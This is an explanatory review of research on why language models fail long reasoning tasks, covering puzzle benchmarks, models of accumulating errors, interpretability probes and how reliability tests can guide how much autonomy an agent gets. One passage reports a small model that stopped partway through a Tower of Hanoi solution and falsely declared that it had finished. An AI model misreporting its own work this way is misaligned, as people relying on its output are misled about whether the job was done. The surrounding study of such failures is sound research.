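The Tower of Hanoi is a simple puzzle that quickly gets longer as discs are added. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and puts the n − 1 back on it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^n − 1.

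| Discs | Moves | Chance of success if p = 0.999 | Chance of success if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | below 0.01% |

If p, the probability of getting each move right, is 0.99, the success rate drops from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight. On a graph with the number of discs along the bottom, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first. Testing for a real break requires plotting accuracy against the number of moves.

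Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H at which a model has a 50% chance of success is 69 steps if its per-step accuracy p is 0.99, 693 if p is 0.999, and 6,931 if p is 0.9999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

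### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple released a study that made the Tower of Hanoi the best-known test of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used it with three other puzzles:

- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
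- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its counterpart without thinking. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

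On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as those with it or better, and wrote less. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzle grew, they thought more at first, then less as they approached this point, although they had plenty of tokens left.

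Length alone didn't determine where the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Most surprisingly, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included the solution method, although following a method should be easier than inventing one. For the Tower of Hanoi, this may be because the models already knew the method, which is in many textbooks. But the researchers got the same result with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

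However, the method supplied for Checker Jumping was poor. It consists of trying every possible move and backing up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, so a model following it still has to search for the solution. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't follow a simple procedure for that puzzle.

### The replies

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote. Malek and colleagues note that it started as a joke but that some of the faults it lists are real.

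The clearest fault was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. Apple tested those sizes anyway and counted every answer as a failure, including any correct answer that the puzzle was impossible.

Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their token limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 12 discs needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit, while 13 discs would need about 82,000. But eight discs need only about 2,600, so the limit can explain failures on the largest towers but not on those where accuracy first collapsed. Lawsen corrected an earlier draft, which had put the limit at about seven discs by assuming that the model rewrote the whole list of moves at every step.

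The revised argument is that models choose to stop early. In one rerun posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This might also explain why the thinking was shorter, since Lawsen reports that on large puzzles models skip the working and go straight to the final list.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for a reliable score. The result shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out, because the program is the same for any number of discs and a model can reproduce it from memory.

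In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers of more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that the first illegal move usually came early, after about 40 or 50 moves with eight discs and about 100 with ten. A model that had merely stopped writing would have left a correct but incomplete list, so this is good evidence that the models made real mistakes. The results may understate how often the models declined to write a full list, though, because the researchers kept only answers in the requested format.

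### Reruns and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, corrected both faults in a rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight discs or more.

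This makes the length of the answer an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors. An eight-disc tower takes at least 255 moves whether the model writes them in one answer or twenty. Starting from the middle also adds some work, because the model has to figure out how far into the solution it is.

River Crossing results were very different when every puzzle had a solution. Gemini moved 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where it often failed. A four-person boat allows a simple routine in which one pair ferries each of the others across in turn, so nobody is ever without their own agent. With five pairs and a three-person boat, there is no such routine and few sequences work, so the puzzle is harder to plan even though it takes fewer crossings.

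Models also got much better at carrying out long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The models had the plan and all the facts, so they could fail only by looking up a number wrongly or adding incorrectly. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps. With thinking, R1 could do more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If those are the lengths at which the success rate falls to half, the p^n model implies an accuracy per step of 99.84% for Claude and 99.97% for GPT-5.

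*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by using a separate request for each move and taking a vote on the answer. This was a success for the whole system, not for one model writing one long list, but it shows that the puzzle's length does not put it out of reach.

### Steady accumulation or a sudden break

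Although p^n explains why success falls, a constant p doesn't fit the data well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at around move 100 with ten discs, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, but it solved it almost every time.

The model also sometimes failed earlier on a larger tower, before move 50 with 12 discs. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves as the solution for ten, so those moves can't have been harder in themselves. The model must have handled them differently because the task was longer. Writing out less of its working would explain the earlier failures, and its thinking did get shorter on large puzzles.

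Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, avoided this complication by always using ten discs and asking only for the first c moves. They numbered the discs in random order, so that the model couldn't recite a memorized list, and gave it a rule for finding which disc to move. The rule uses the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves.

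Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, even though the task no longer required planning. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, accuracy was close to 100% on short versions, then fell faster with length than a constant error rate would predict. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention that build up as the text grows and affect the output only once they are large enough to change a token.

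Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of plausible wrong tokens. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The next table compares this with a constant error rate. Both curves give 63% at 100 steps, with r set to 0.0001:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Errors that build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | over 99.9% |
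| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

A steep fall can therefore come from a gradual build-up of noise, without a sudden loss of the ability to reason. The formula's good fit doesn't prove that attention is the source of the noise, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many shapes. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted again when the prompt required a single method.

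Another experiment supports this explanation more directly. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, which labeled each digit with its place. The labels helped, as they should if the model had been confusing similar digits. With them, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can make a model more likely to make new ones, which is another reason why p falls during a task. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step of the adding task but completed 15 steps less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have completed them 86% of the time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the text contained, the more new ones the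 models made. The models also did somewhat worse late in the task when all the earlier answers were correct, so length had a separate effect. Thinking models weren't affected by earlier mistakes, so those mistakes can't explain their failures.

#### A few hard steps

Errors can also cluster in particular steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2 the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time.

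A single step like that is enough to make most attempts at the task fail. If a model has a 99.99% chance of getting each of 254 moves right and a 30% chance on the one remaining move, it will complete the puzzle only 29% of the time.

Voting makes the difference between these patterns easy to see. Suppose the model answers repeatedly until one of two answers leads by three votes. The right answer wins with probability

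p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If each vote has a 92% chance of being right, the right answer wins 99.93% of the time. That would raise the chance of completing the eight-disc puzzle from practically zero to about 85%. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely, as it would on the Alice in Wonderland problem.

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with different steps, so the models weren't simply failing at the hardest steps in the puzzle. Having the model write out the next eight moves instead of one often fixed the error. With this method and some voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move version of Checker Jumping, which has 17 checkers of each colour, in 80% of runs.

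#### Defining a collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They conclude that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, arguing that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning.

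That conclusion doesn't follow. They place the collapse where accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point. Some of their puzzles also grow exponentially, so even a model that followed the right method with a small, constant error rate would appear to collapse. Their results show that models from around the end of 2025 still had limits on these puzzles, but not what caused those limits.

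### Planning, execution and refusal

A model that fails a long task may not know what to do, may make a mistake while doing it, or may decline to write it all out. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A tester can separate these causes, at least roughly:

| Test | Failure to plan | Failure to execute | Refusal to write it out |
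|---|---|---|---|
| Give the exact rule for each step | The score rises | The score stays low | The score stays low |
| Find the first error in the list | It often comes early, even in short tasks | It comes after many correct steps | There is none, but the list is incomplete |
| Ask for a program that prints the list | The program is wrong | The program is right | The program is right |

Asking the model for a program is the weakest of these tests when the puzzle is famous, because the model may have memorized the code. An unfamiliar puzzle with an equally simple rule would be better.

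These tests suggest that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi mostly because they make mistakes in carrying out the method. They followed it correctly for dozens of moves before making an illegal one, and accuracy still fell when Raju and Netrapalli supplied the exact rule. Some of the failures on the tallest towers were refusals. In River Crossing with few seats, the models seem to have failed at planning, since they went wrong within a few moves even though the solution is short. They seem to have failed at planning in the travel task too.

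One answer can contain more than one kind of failure. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is smaller. It wrote about 40 more invalid moves, stopped at move 63, and declared that all the discs had reached the last peg. Besides failing to execute the moves correctly, the model stopped halfway and wrongly reported that it had finished.

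## What happens inside the model when an answer goes wrong

When Qwen3-4B put disc 5 on top of disc 3, its list of moves showed where it went wrong but not why. It may have lost track of disc 3, or it may have known where disc 3 was and applied the wrong rule. Either fault would lead to the same illegal move. Control problems help, but they only show that a model can do a step in another setting, not that it did the step in the failed attempt.

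A wrong answer to a two-step question can also have more than one cause. A model that answers each step correctly on its own but can't name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may never have identified John Lennon, or it may have identified him too late to retrieve his wife's name. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened. If the developer has published the model's parameters, they can run the model themselves, record its internal activity and change that activity partway through.

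### Reading a provisional answer at each layer

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B) that each add something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a fixed table of numbers. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which the model converts into a probability.

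The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this last step early:

1. Run the model on a prompt and save the hidden state after each layer.
2. Take the hidden state from one of the middle layers and skip the remaining layers.
3. Multiply it by the output table and see which tokens are most probable.
4. Do the same for every other layer.

In symbols, the provisional probabilities at layer l are

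p(l) = softmax(W · h(l))

where h(l) is the hidden state, W is the output table, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the lens on Llama 3 3B. In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, such as "auténtico" for "bogus". The English opposite (here, "authentic") usually became prominent in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did.

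The lens can miss a word if a middle layer stores it in a different form from the one the output table reads. It can also show a word that has no effect on the answer. To find out whether a word affects the answer, researchers have to change the model's internal representation of it and see whether the answer changes.

### Copying activity from a successful run

Activation patching needs two similar prompts, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong:

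1. Run the successful prompt and save the hidden states at every layer.
2. Run the failed prompt, but stop at a chosen layer.
3. Replace the hidden states of certain tokens with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
5. Repeat the process at each of the other layers.

If the answer is now right, the copied hidden states contained something that the failed run lacked. If no single layer corrects the answer, the fault may be spread over several layers, or the researchers may have copied the wrong tokens.

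### Reworded problems in three open models

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used both methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 677 grade-school math problems from GSM8K with a variant that had the same meaning. The variants changed either the names (341 problems) or the format of the numbers (336 problems), for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a "flip" when a model solved the original but not the variant.

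| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after a change of names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after a change of number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips overall | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips corrected by patching one layer | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates leave out problems that a model got wrong at first but solved after the rewording, so they aren't the same as a loss of accuracy.

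The logit lens showed that the provisional answers to the two versions diverged earlier when the model flipped. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6 for other pairs. Han and colleagues also measured how often the gap between the two runs widened from one layer to the next. Neither measure predicted individual failures well. Given one flipped pair and one other pair, the better measure identified the flipped pair only 59–68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

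The patching results differed much more between models. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread widely. That may be right, but the near-zero scores are odd. Patching the changed words at a very early layer is almost the same as putting the original words back, so it should nearly always work. One possible problem is that a new name can have more tokens than the old one, which shifts later tokens out of line with the saved run, but it isn't clear why that would affect Llama less.

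Another of their experiments also casts doubt on the idea that Qwen's failures are widely spread. The researchers switched off one component of one layer at a time. In Qwen, switching off the component that processes each token separately corrected 29 of the same 60 failures, although patching had corrected none. On average, this worked in only about two of the 28 layers per problem. Many of these failures may have been close calls that almost any disturbance could correct. Random disturbances of the same size would be a useful control.

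Finding the right layer also did little to help repair failures. The best repair added the average difference between the original and reworded runs to the model's hidden states. It corrected 27 of 222 failures in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. Patching has an advantage over this kind of repair because it copies from a successful run of the same problem, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

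Han and colleagues take Llama's higher repair rate as support for their classification. But Llama's lead over Qwen could be due to chance. With only three models, the one they expected to be easiest to repair would rank first by luck a third of the time.

### Following the bridge entity through the layers

Two-step questions are easier to trace because researchers know which intermediate result to look for. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", that result, called the bridge entity, is John Lennon. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for bridge entities in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study began with 82,020 questions and, to exclude shortcuts, removed any that a model could answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

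They used Patchscopes, which can detect names in early layers that the logit lens misses. It copies a hidden state into a placeholder at the end of a new prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the hidden state represents Lennon, the model should continue by describing him.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity, such as Lennon, first appeared around layer 9, at the end of the phrase naming the song. The final answer appeared around layer 13 or 14, at the end of the prompt. When the model knew both facts but got the full question wrong, the bridge entity didn't appear until around layer 12. By then, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact needed for the second step.

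However, in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. The method also found the bridge entity in only 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the answer was right.

Biran and colleagues then tested the explanation with "back-patching". They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer of the same run and let the model continue. This gives the model another chance to use the early layers, which may store the second fact. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures.

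That range is a best case, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may be luck. A fairer test would choose one pair in advance and use it on new questions. Still, back-patching adds no new facts to the model, so the result is reasonable evidence that some failures come from the order of processing rather than missing knowledge.

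#### Answers without a visible bridge

Models don't always seem to use the bridge entity to reach an answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked Llama 3 3B for the birth year of a film's director, where the director is the bridge entity. When the model answered correctly, the logit lens typically showed no sign of the director. The lens could have missed a representation of the director, but a version of Patchscopes gave similar results.

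Across the tasks, whether an intermediate step was visible was only weakly related to accuracy. It was more closely related to how the model represents inputs and answers. For some tasks, adding the same list of numbers to any input's representation brings it close to the representation of the right answer. The model was less likely to show an intermediate step on these tasks, which suggests that it had learned a direct link from input to answer.

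#### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models work through the steps in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average layer at which each item first appeared in Llama 3 8B:

| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, where the prompt names the subject | Final answer, at the end of the prompt |
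|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two steps, the order is what Biran and colleagues would expect. But with four steps, the answer appears before the first bridge entity, so the model can't have needed to finish the first step to reach the answer.

Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers bring up many likely items at once and that later layers select among them. For example, if a question asks for the official language of a country, "English" is a likely answer before the model has worked out which country it is. So when the right answer appears early, it may be only a good guess. The researchers checked that the model knew each separate fact, but that doesn't rule out a shortcut.

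The researchers also tested whether these early signals affect the answer by replacing hidden states with ones from a run in which they had scrambled the subject. In GPT-J, the early states at the end of the prompt mattered more than those at the subject. In Llama 3, they mattered much less. The early guess may therefore be important mainly in weaker models. The study gives good reason not to assume that a four-step question is just a longer two-step one, but it doesn't overturn the finding about two-step questions.

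### Damaging the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can change the text instead of the hidden states. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. Each model saw an intact version and a damaged version of 100 problems for each kind of damage:

| Damage | Average accuracy, intact | Average accuracy, damaged |
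|---|---|---|
| A wrong result in a calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| A change of units, such as minutes to seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Unnecessary extra remarks | 97.8% | 97.4% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives half of the total away. The damaged solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, when the right answer is 28.

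Small models were the most likely to accept a wrong result. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% on the intact versions to 22% on the damaged ones, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2's fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from 98% to 99%. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash identified a figure of $89 as a typing error, recalculated it as $33 and used the new figure.

So the small models relied heavily on the steps they were given, while most of the larger ones could check those steps against the question. Written steps may still affect the larger models' answers, since Gemini reached its answer by writing out a corrected step. A model that left the error uncorrected and still gave the right answer would be better evidence that its answer didn't depend on the written steps. Mistral Large recalculated the same $89 correctly, but its solution didn't identify the figure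 it had corrected.

Other kinds of damage were weaker tests. The versions with extra remarks kept the whole correct solution, so the model could just copy the answer. Some questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds was hard to mark wrong.

The damaged steps also came from the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning. A model asked to finish someone else's solution may treat the first part as correct, so the results can't show how often it would catch its own mistakes. Size may not be the cause of the larger models' improvement, because they also differ from the small ones in age and training, and several companies don't disclose their models' sizes.

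### Findings limited to small open models

The studies of internal activity cover a narrow range of models:

| Finding | Models in which researchers observed it |
|---|---|
| One layer can correct most flips in one model and almost none in another | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters |
| The bridge entity appears later when the answer is wrong | Four of six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters |
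| A right answer can appear without a visible bridge entity | Several models with 3–13 billion parameters |
| The answer to a four-step question can appear before the first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B |

These findings may not hold for the commercial models of late 2026. Han and colleagues got completely different patching results from three models of nearly the same size, so even another small model might not behave like any of them. Models with looped layers, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly has, may be less likely to run out of layers before the second step.

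The experiments with damaged reasoning include large commercial models, but they show only how those models respond to errors. They can't show which part of the network detects an error, because outsiders have no access to the models' hidden states.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Song and colleagues describe some reasoning failures as intrinsic to the architecture of language models. Taken literally, this means no training could remove them from a transformer.

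The strongest argument for such a limit concerns the number of layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal. Given a widely accepted assumption in computer science, the proof shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems in one pass if the number of steps grows with the input. One example is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of any size.

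This limit is real, but it doesn't explain why a model with 32 layers would fail to combine two facts. It also applies only to a single pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning uses many passes.

Zhang and colleagues' test is more direct because they could change the architecture and the training separately. Looping the layers fixed most of the ordinary model's failures on questions whose second fact had never been used as a second step in training, so the architecture seems to have caused those failures.

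But they also gave the ordinary transformer's upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, with no two-step questions. The model then did much better on the questions it had been failing. The ordinary transformer was therefore capable of the task, but its usual training hadn't taught its upper layers how to do it. Looping didn't fully solve the problem. On facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language, looped models answered only 62–79% of the questions whose second step they hadn't practised.

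Training data also affects whether a model learns to combine facts at all. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers first memorized their examples and only much later learned a general way to combine facts. The models learned this faster when the training data had more two-step examples for each single fact. Ordinary text often has too few, but adding artificial examples can make up the difference.

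Gaps in the training data also explain why Bhatia's puzzle model failed on nearly finished boards, and suitable training data reduces the reversal curse.

Larger models and thinking help too. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model failed a two-step task after getting both steps right separately:

| Comparison | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
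| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which thinks first | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which thinks first | 41% | 31% |

The improvement from size levelled off, as Llama did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Some of the remaining failures may also come from the prompt, which gave ten examples and left the model to infer the task. But thinking makes this kind of failure much less common, so it can't be an unavoidable result of using a transformer.

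*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes a more careful argument. It predicts that models would easily solve its simple test problems if they trained on them. But all their other training hadn't already taught them to solve such easy problems, and the essay argues that this makes it doubtful that this kind of architecture can handle new kinds of reasoning.

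This is a fair objection to fixing failures one at a time, since a model that has practised one puzzle may still fail the next. But poor generalization could come from the training data or the training method as easily as from the architecture. The essay's examples also involve models from early 2025, and newer models have since proved previously unproved theorems, so it is no longer plausible that models in general cannot reason about anything new.

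The evidence supports only the claim that transformers with ordinary training often fail to combine facts in one pass when their training included few examples that use those facts together. To find out how much of the remaining problem comes from the architecture, a developer would have to train large models of different designs on the same data and compare their errors.

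## Using test results to decide how much autonomy to give

A company that wants an AI agent to do its bookkeeping needs to know how often the work will go wrong and what will happen when it does. The company usually can't look inside the model, and it doesn't need to know whether the architecture or the training causes the errors. A test score helps it estimate how often errors will happen, but it has to look at the job itself to work out their consequences.

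### From a score to a decision

A sensible procedure has these steps:

1. Name the task narrowly enough to test it. "Bookkeeping" is too broad, but "match this month's bank payments to invoices and pay the bills that are due" has a right answer.
2. Set the highest failure rate the company can tolerate.
3. Count the steps, because small error rates add up over a long task.
4. Find out who would notice an error, and how soon.
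5. Work out whether anyone could undo it. A wrong match in a ledger takes a minute to fix, but money sent to the wrong account may never come back.

The company should set the tolerable rate before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum results in advance for this kind of work, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes would do more damage. It also advises against merging the results into one score, because several good results could hide a serious weakness.

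If the company bears the cost of its own mistakes, it can calculate the rate. Using the agent makes financial sense as long as its failure rate is below

f + (H − A) / C

where f is how often a person fails at the same task, H is the cost of having a person do it, A is the cost of having the agent do it, and C is the cost of a failure. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $100 and gets the job wrong 1% of the time, while the agent costs $5. If someone would spot an error the same day and fix it for $500, the company can tolerate a failure rate of 20%. If the error would go unnoticed and cost $20,000, the limit is about 1.5%. The last two steps of the procedure therefore matter as much as the agent's score, since they largely determine C.

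This calculation is unsuitable when a failure could kill someone or ruin the company. In those cases, engineers limit the failure rate directly. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Forty steps and a checker

Suppose the bookkeeping job takes 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the job, the chance of success is 0.995^40, or about 82%. An 18% failure rate is barely acceptable if a failure costs $500, and far too high if it costs $20,000.

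If a person or a second model checks each step and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the chance of success rises to 0.9995^40, or about 98%. The remaining failure rate of about 2% is still slightly above the 1.5% limit for expensive failures. The company could have a person approve each payment before the money leaves, which would turn many expensive errors into cheap ones.

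The 98% depends on the checker having the same chance of catching every error. If the checker is another language model, it may have learned from much of the same text and have some of the same weaknesses. An agent that misreads "payable 30 days after the end of the month" as 30 days from the invoice date may have its work approved by a checker that misreads the phrase in the same way. The next table shows what happens when the checker misses some kinds of error every time and catches nine in ten of the others:

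| Share of the agent's errors that the checker can never see | Share of all errors caught | Chance that the 40-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 72% | 95% |
| 50% | 45% | 90% |
| All | 0% | 82% |

If the checker shares half of the agent's blind spots, the failure rate is 10% instead of 2%. Adding a third model with the same blind spots would barely help. A checker that works differently is more useful, such as a program that confirms that the payments add up to the change in the bank balance.

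Testing a checker on planted errors can easily make it look better than it is, because testers plant the errors they think of. A better test uses mistakes the agent actually made, which people found by reviewing its work independently.

Checkers can also introduce errors by "correcting" steps that were right. Since 199 of every 200 steps are right before checking, even rare false alarms matter. If the checker spoils one correct step in a thousand, the chance of success falls from 98% to 94%, even with no shared blind spots.

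The agent's own errors may not be independent either. If 39 of the steps never fail and the remaining one, converting a foreign currency, fails 20% of the time, the average success rate is still 99.5% per step, and the job succeeds 80% of the time. A general-purpose checker that can't detect currency errors would leave the job's success rate at 80%, whereas a calculator for that one step might prevent nearly all the failures. Errors can also cluster in a few bad runs, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, with four errors on average, and the others have none, the average success rate per step is again 99.5%, but 95% of jobs succeed.

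The safest approach is to test the whole job with the checker in place, because the result doesn't depend on assumptions about how errors combine. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that fewer than 2% of bookkeeping jobs go wrong would take 150 different jobs without a failure.

### What repeated runs show about agents

Developers often publish much less evidence than that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes the many papers that report only the average success rate, too often from a single run. With 500 tasks, chance can move the score by a couple of points between runs if the agent might pass or fail most of them. A single run also can't show which tasks the agent passes only some of the time.

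For a manager, results on individual tasks matter more than the average score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them on every run, on some runs, or never. A manager could delegate the first kind to the agent, have someone check its work on the second, and keep the third for people.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, has enough data to try basing autonomy on test results. It gave 13 agents three attempts at each task and grouped the tasks as "go", "divert" and "stop". On the 48 "go" tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%, which works out to 15 tasks solved on all three attempts, 11 on one or two, and 22 on none. It never solved any of the 18 "divert" tasks, so running it again and picking the best answer would not have helped.

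GLM-5.3-Flash varied more on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite. A company that chose between them on overall consistency could easily pick the one that varies more on the tasks it needs done.

Three clean runs are too few to justify delegating a particular task, however, because they are compatible with a failure rate of 63%. More runs help, but the number needed depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for an estimated pass^8 (the chance of eight successes in a row) of 2.2%. The estimate is calculated correctly but is very unstable, since one more success would have raised it to 20% and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. An agent with a steady 80% success rate has a true pass^8 of 17%. To estimate pass^8, a tester should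 run the task many more than ten times.

Repeated runs are also useful when a developer replaces a model. Suppose the new version always solves 12 tasks that the old one didn't always solve, but is unreliable on 10 that the old one always solved. The total has risen by two, but a company that had delegated those 10 tasks is worse off. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses McNemar's test for such comparisons, which counts only the tasks that became reliable or stopped being reliable. The difference between 12 and 10 is not significant on this test, so it isn't good evidence that the new version is more reliable overall.

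#### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that 24 months of new releases had brought only small gains in reliability, despite much larger gains in capability. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changes in wording or surroundings, predictability, and safety (how severe the failures are).

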